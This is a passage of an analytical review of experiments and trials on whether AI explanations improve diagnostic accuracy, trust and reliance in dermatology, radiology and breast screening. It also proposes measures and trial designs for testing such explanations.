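The evidence for the small increase in confidence is weaker than it looks. With ten pairs of scores, the test that Nicolson and colleagues used cannot give a p-value below 2/1,024, or about 0.002. They report a p-value far below 0.001 for the rise in confidence after the predictions appeared, so they must have pooled ratings of individual images. Their result for explanations (p = 0.014) presumably has the same problem, and is weak evidence of how other clinicians would respond.

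Neither paper's main text compares confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that readers who liked the explanations used them to calibrate their confidence, because these readers gave more ratings of 2 and 4 and fewer of 3. This wider spread of ratings is useful only if the diagnoses rated 4 were more accurate than those rated 2.

### When more trust is an improvement

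Trust should follow the AI's correctness. On individual images, that means higher trust when the advice is right than when it is wrong, and a good explanation should widen this gap:

trust gap = average trust when advice is right − average trust when advice is wrong

If an explanation raises both averages equally, it has made the AI more persuasive without helping readers judge it. Chanda and colleagues do not report the gap between these averages in their main text, but two of their results suggest that trust depended on things other than whether the AI was right. With explanations, clinicians trusted the AI equally whether it had found weak or strong evidence (6.96 and 6.95). When clinician and AI both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the AI cited the same features as the clinician (correlation 0.23). Shared reasons are reassuring, but both can misdiagnose a case for the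 same reason.

To measure trust in the system as a whole, researchers can randomly assign readers to a more or less accurate AI. People lost trust after blatant errors in the chatbot videos, but a lay reader may not notice a wrong diagnosis. If an explanation raises trust equally in an AI that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 90%, it makes the weaker AI more dangerous. More trust would have been useful in the ultrasound study, where clinicians' average error was still 14.3 days with explanations, compared with 9.4 days for the model.

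### Opinion surveys

Some studies mainly ask doctors what they think of explanations. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people, whom they describe as physicians although 15% were medical students. Participants rated eight explanation formats and a prediction without an explanation. The favourite was a written report combined with a box around the suspected disease on a chest X-ray. It scored 4.18 out of 5 for being understandable and 3.88 for being usable in practice. Heat maps scored lower on both measures than the prediction without an explanation.

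Designers can use such ratings to discard formats that doctors find confusing, but not to tell which format leads to better diagnoses. Wagner and Schlippe also asked for diagnoses, and 32% of those made with the favourite format were wrong and another 20% partly wrong. Half of the AI's diagnoses were deliberately wrong, and the paper reports no unaided diagnoses for comparison, so these figures don't show whether the favourite format helped or harmed. Each format also came with only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis, too few to separate the effect of the format from the difficulty of the X-rays.

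Clinicians' opinions of AI explanations sometimes match their performance. In the ultrasound study, those who found the explanations more helpful also tended to improve more (correlation 0.74, p = 0.014). But with only ten participants, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the researchers also tested many other characteristics. They cite an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues in which doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

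### What to measure, and how to read the results

For a two-option task, readers should give a diagnosis and a percentage confidence before and after each piece of advice. Researchers can use these four answers to measure accuracy, reliance, calibration and trust in each prediction. At the end of the session, before learning their score, readers should complete a validated scale that measures trust and distrust separately, and estimate how often the AI was right. Comparing that estimate with the AI's real accuracy shows whether they trust it too much or too little. Questions about satisfaction with the explanation should come last, so they don't influence the trust ratings.

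Excluding participants who give identical trust ratings needs care, because they might sincerely trust the AI to the same degree throughout. According to Nature Portfolio's *Reporting Summary* for the melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues planned to exclude anyone who gave the same trust rating for all 15 images, but no participant did.

The table suggests how to interpret a change when readers with explanations are compared with readers who get the same advice alone.

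| Result with explanations | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Trust up, reliance unchanged | Readers like the AI more but decide as before | Whether they already followed nearly all the advice |
| Reliance up, trust unchanged | The explanations persuade case by case, or following the AI saves effort | Whether readers switch more to right advice than to wrong advice |
| Trust and reliance up for right and wrong advice alike | The AI has become more persuasive | The harm on images with wrong advice |
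| Trust and reliance up for right advice and down for wrong advice | Readers judge the advice better | Whether this also holds on new images |
| Trust down, accuracy up | Readers have noticed real faults | Whether they still accept right advice |
| Confidence up, accuracy unchanged | Readers are more overconfident, or less underconfident than before | The Brier score |

In this table, "unchanged" means that the confidence interval excludes any change large enough to matter. A non-significant test is not enough to show this. Nicolson and colleagues found no significant effect on reliance, although the average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71. A rough confidence interval for that change, based on their published figures, runs from a fall of 0.16 to a rise of 0.28, so the explanations could have made these clinicians rely on the AI considerably more.

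## What the experiments show together and how far they carry over

Reviews of explanations in medical imaging mostly report benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust or confidence increased in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of the 34 that measured it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice, and just two of those found that they did.

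### Why counting positive studies misleads

The count for diagnostic performance mixes two comparisons, because Ud Din and colleagues accepted either AI without explanations or no AI as the baseline. In one of the studies they rated most reliable, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. The review gives the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect, but the heat map added only 0.8 percentage points, which was not a significant gain.

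As a hypothetical example, suppose the AI's advice raises accuracy by 6 points and explanations add nothing. A study with a standard error of 2 points that compares explained AI with no AI will still find a significant improvement about 85% of the time. If 27 of 34 studies made that comparison, about 23 would report a benefit, which is the number the review found. Explanations may still be useful, but we can't determine that from the count.

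Small samples can distort the count in the other direction. About two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer. If an explanation's true benefit is 3 points and a study's standard error is also 3 points, the study has only a 17% chance of finding a significant benefit. A count of such studies would make a useful explanation look ineffective, unless researchers mainly published the studies that found a benefit.

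The results also depend on how accurate the AI's advice is. Readers given a text explanation can do better than those given only the prediction when the AI is usually right, and worse when it is often wrong. Two teams could therefore test the same text on equally skilled readers and reach opposite conclusions.

A narrower count is less favourable to explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with explained and unexplained AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Trust rose in four studies, fell in three and stayed the same in three. Some of the falls occurred when the AI explained wrong advice, so they should be counted as good outcomes rather than failures.

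A single study can also report both benefits and problems. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies on explanations or the communication of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits and 22 reported problems with some formats, such as over-reliance or extra mental effort, so at least seven must have reported both.

### Dermatologists who saw the explanations second

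*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a 2.8-point gain in accuracy, one of the few significant benefits found by comparing explained with unexplained advice. Each of the 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 moles with the AI's prediction. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same moles in the same order, but with the features behind the prediction named and outlined. The gain is equivalent to less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist across the 16 moles.

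Everyone saw the explanations second, so practice may have contributed to the measured effect. Dermatologists can get better at a task without remembering the images, so the researchers' evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly doesn't rule this out. The p-value of 0.013 also doesn't account for how much the explanation effect varies between the study's 48 images. Accounting for this would raise the p-value to roughly 0.25 if the effect varies by 15 points, or to about 0.03 if it varies by 5 points.

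The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and counted fixations, or moments when the gaze rests on one point. Without explanations, dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations per case when they agreed with the AI and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Explanations therefore added about the same number of fixations in both situations, some of them presumably from reading the explanations. When the AI was wrong, the number of fixations did not differ significantly with and without explanations, so the eye-tracking offers little evidence that explanations made dermatologists look more closely when they most needed to.

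### Boxes against examples on chest X-rays

An experiment published in 2024 tested two kinds of explanation with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician judged eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right on six and wrong on two. Half of the design used *local* explanations, which drew boxes around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The other half used *global* explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

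When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples, a significant difference. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also spent about four seconds less on the advice when it came with boxes. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the boxes helped physicians or the examples hindered them.

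The X-ray experiment gives unusually clear evidence that wrong advice can mislead doctors. The experimenters randomly chose which X-rays came with wrong advice, so the difficulty of the images cannot explain why accuracy was 89% with right advice and 25% with wrong advice. The software may have encouraged reliance by letting physicians accept the AI's report without typing anything. Even so, the result agrees with Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment.

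The advantage of boxes also conflicts with Ud Din and colleagues' conclusion that example-based explanations have the most consistent benefits. Their evidence is limited. The largest supporting study compared three kinds of explanation among 118 people who were not medical experts, and the two studies that reported protection against wrong advice had 10 and 16 clinicians. The X-ray experiment also has a weakness, because radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples, and an AI's own explanations would probably be less precise.

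### Four formats that doctors trusted differently

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease with a conversational AI. The AI explained its diagnoses with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Each doctor used all four formats with both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the AI. They judged five cases in each of the eight combinations, choosing from three possible diagnoses.

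The format made no significant difference to accuracy, which ranged from 95.5% to 97.3%. With 220 decisions per format, the best and worst formats differed by only about four correct answers. Scores this close to the maximum leave almost no room for an explanation to help. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it could not have measured the effect of providing them, even with harder cases.

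Trust varied much more than accuracy. Highlighted text scored 4.17 out of 5 for trust and tables scored 3.02, but doctors were almost equally accurate with both formats. A hospital that chose a format by its trust score would therefore have no reason to expect better diagnoses.

Making the AI less reliable lowered trust from 4.66 to 2.72 and accuracy from 97.5% to 95.5%. Doctors noticed the AI's errors and mostly rejected them, probably because the cases were easy enough to solve without it. The decision tree was the quickest format with the more reliable AI, at 79 seconds per case, but took 107 seconds with the less reliable one. The time for tables rose only from 85 to 91 seconds. A format that saves time when the AI is reliable may therefore lose that advantage when doctors have to check the AI's work.

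### Lay people searching for the name of a rash

Google researchers Sayres and Liu (2026), in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, describe a much larger experiment, published in *JAMA Dermatology*, with 2,345 US adults. The participants had looked for information about a skin concern in the past year, according to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026). They saw photographs and a medical history from a real case and imagined that the case was their own.

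One group used ordinary tools such as web search. A second saw three to seven possible conditions suggested by an AI, with textbook pictures and information about each. A third saw the same display, but the suggestions secretly came from a panel of dermatologists. The third group's results show how much people might gain from an AI that always matched the panel.

People named the condition correctly 8% of the time with web search, 23% with the AI and 36% with the dermatologists' suggestions. The last figure is the score of lay people who saw the dermatologist panel's answers, although *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes it as the panel's own performance. Even with expert suggestions, most people did not name the right condition, so better predictions alone would leave much of the problem unsolved.

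Knowing the name also did little to help people choose a next step, such as treating the condition at home or seeing a doctor urgently. The AI did not significantly improve this choice. With the dermatologists' suggestions, 63.5% chose correctly, compared with 60% in the web-search group. Among people who used the AI, 30% chose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would, compared with 27% of the web-search group. Measuring only diagnostic accuracy would not have revealed this possible harm.

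The pictures and descriptions helped people choose among the suggestions, so they worked partly as explanations. But no group saw only a list of names, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the pictures from that of the list.

### The results side by side

The table groups the main comparisons by reader. Differences are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Readers | Study | Comparison | Outcome |
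|---|---|---|---|
| 2,345 lay people | Sayres and Liu | AI suggestions with pictures against web search | +15 |
| 623 lay people, in four support groups | Xu and colleagues | Text explanation against bare prediction | +2.9, not significant |
| 153 primary care physicians, in four support groups | Xu and colleagues | Text explanation against bare prediction | −8.1, not significant |
| 22 general practitioners | Chu and colleagues | Four explanation formats | At most 1.8 apart, not significant |
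| 220 physicians | Chest X-ray experiment | Boxes against examples | +7.5 with right advice; −2.5 with wrong advice, not significant |
| 47 radiologists | Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning against standard output | +7.2, but the diagnoses also differed |
| 35 neurosurgeons | Brain-scan study | Heat map added to prediction | +0.8, not significant |
| 116 clinicians | *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* | Named features added to prediction | +0.9, not significant |
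| 76 dermatologists | *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | Named features added to prediction | +2.8 |

Five rows of the table compare the same kind of AI support with and without an explanation, keeping the source of the diagnoses the same. Four of them show gains of 0.8 to 2.9 points, and the fifth, for primary care physicians, is too uncertain to contradict the others. However, in three of the four studies with gains, the explanation always came last, so some or all of the improvement could be due to practice. The largest figure in the table comes from comparing an AI tool with web search, so it provides almost no evidence about explanations.

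### What could reverse a result in practice

An effect measured in an experiment may be larger or smaller in a clinic, or it may change direction. For explanations that mainly persuade, the direction depends on who is usually right when the reader and the AI disagree. If there are two possible diagnoses, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. If an explanation makes readers switch more often without helping them choose when to switch, then:

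average gain per extra switch = *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

Such an explanation raises accuracy if *q* is above 50% and lowers it if *q* is below 50%. In Xu and colleagues' study of moles, lay readers classified 69.7% of images correctly without help, and the AI classified 83.3% correctly. If the readers' errors were unrelated to the AI's, the AI was right in about 68% of their disagreements, so persuading readers to follow it raised their accuracy.

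Patient history could change whether persuasive explanations help. A doctor may know that a mole has grown in the past month, which an AI cannot see in a single photograph. If such knowledge raised readers' unaided accuracy to 85%, the AI would be right in only 47% of disagreements, and the same persuasive text would do more harm than good. But a history might also make explanations more useful, because a doctor who reads that the AI used only shape and colour would know what it had left out.

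**Prevalence** could determine whether making an AI's warnings more convincing helps or harms people, even if the AI's overall accuracy stayed the same. Suppose an AI correctly classifies 85% of melanomas and 85% of harmless moles. In an experiment where half the moles are melanomas, 85% of its melanoma warnings are right. In a group of 10,000 moles with 100 melanomas, it would give 85 correct warnings and 1,485 false alarms, so only about 5% of its warnings would be right. An explanation that made the warnings more convincing would help in the experiment, but in practice it would mostly frighten people with harmless moles. The AI's reassurances would be right 99.8% of the time, but the 15 melanomas it missed could be fatal.

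Repeated use could change the effect of explanations in either direction. A reader may study the first heat map carefully but ignore heat maps by the hundredth case. Another may learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes and become better at rejecting those mistakes. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to observe such changes. The four studies they found in real or nearly real clinical settings had mixed results. In one, 45 emergency physicians received an AI's predictions and heat maps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. Another reported better diagnosis across three hospitals.

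**Newer models** could also reverse a result, because they may write more accurate descriptions than GPT-4V did, or more persuasive justifications of wrong diagnoses. More accurate advice would raise *q*, making persuasion more useful, but it might also give readers less practice at spotting errors. Reweighting existing data can roughly estimate the effect of more accurate advice, but measuring how people respond to better writing requires a new experiment.

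The lack of real consequences in an experiment is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. A participant loses little by copying the AI, while a doctor responsible for a patient has a reason to check it. More checking should reduce both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice, though it might reduce them unequally if doctors check a possible cancer more carefully than a mole that is probably harmless.

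Showing each reader only a dozen images mainly makes the estimates less precise. An imprecise estimate can point in the wrong direction by chance, but unlike a missing patient history, a small number of images does not itself favour one kind of support. More readers and a larger image pool would solve most of this problem, but not the others. For example, a very large experiment with an unrealistic share of melanomas would still produce precise estimates that might not hold in practice.

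### A field trial of AI in breast screening

Field trials can avoid many of these limits. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a Swedish trial for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also supported the radiologists' decisions (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

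The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% CI 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI would be acceptable if it increased interval cancers by less than 20%, and the upper confidence limit, an 18% increase, is just below that. The difference was only about 11 cancers, too few to establish that AI reduced them.

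Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises an earlier analysis, which found that AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. These results come from real patients at real-world prevalence, and the radiologists who read the images were responsible for the outcome.

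The trial was not designed to test explanations. Women in the AI group had their mammograms read by a different number of radiologists, who also had AI support. Either change could have produced the benefit. We don't know whether the results would have been different if the software had shown the same risk scores without further information about the image.

Repeating the trial with and without explanations would be extremely difficult. Detecting a fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 with 80% power would take about 590,000 women in each group. An explanation would probably have a smaller effect than the whole AI system, so the trial might need even more women.

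### A trial that tests both AI and explanations

A trial in dermatology clinics would be more practical, because a suspicious mole is much more likely to be cancer than a routine mammogram is to show it. The trial could randomise clinics first and then doctors. A third of the clinics would continue as usual and the others would introduce an AI. In the AI clinics, half of the doctors would see only its predictions, and the other half would see the same predictions with explanations.

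Comparing the clinics would test whether AI helps patients, while comparing the doctors within the AI clinics would isolate the effect of the explanations. Each doctor should keep the same kind of support for a year, so that the results cover the period after the novelty wears off. The researchers should also use one version of the AI throughout, or introduce any update to both groups on the same day.

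The main outcomes would be missed melanomas and unnecessary biopsies. Doctors do not biopsy every mole, so patients with unbiopsied moles would need a follow-up examination, perhaps a year later. Otherwise, the study would not count melanomas that doctors left alone because of the AI.

To measure reliance, the software could ask doctors for a diagnosis before showing the AI's advice. It should be enough to do this for a random tenth of patients, whereas doing it for every patient would turn the trial into a test of diagnosing before seeing advice. Because it would be unethical to give doctors deliberately wrong advice about real patients, they could instead judge a few archived cases each month, including some that the AI really got wrong. Comparing the first month with the last would show whether the doctors had become better at rejecting wrong advice.

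If doctors who see only the AI's prediction make the right decision about 80% of moles, detecting a rise to 83% would take about 2,600 moles per group if every decision were independent. But decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. If each doctor judges 50 moles and differences between doctors account for 2% of the variation, the trial would need about 5,200 moles and 104 doctors in each of the two AI groups. If one mole in five were a melanoma, a trial of that size could detect a change of roughly 5 percentage points or more in the share of melanomas that doctors catch, but it could miss smaller harms. The comparison with clinics that have no AI would need its own sample-size calculation.

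To study the public, researchers could use an app that people already have. The Hospitalist describes a Dutch skin-cancer app that was available to 2.2 million insured people by 2021, although only about 1% used it. In an earlier comparison, users were more likely than non-users to be diagnosed with skin cancer or a precancerous condition, but also with a harmless growth. Some users may already have been more worried about their skin, so the researchers then began a randomised trial with roughly 226,000 adults.

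With so few users, a trial that randomly offered the whole population an app with or without explanations would mostly compare people who never opened it. Randomising people when they first submit a photograph would avoid this. Both groups would get the same risk rating, and one would also get an explanation. Researchers could then use insurance records to find out who went to a doctor and how many of them had cancer.
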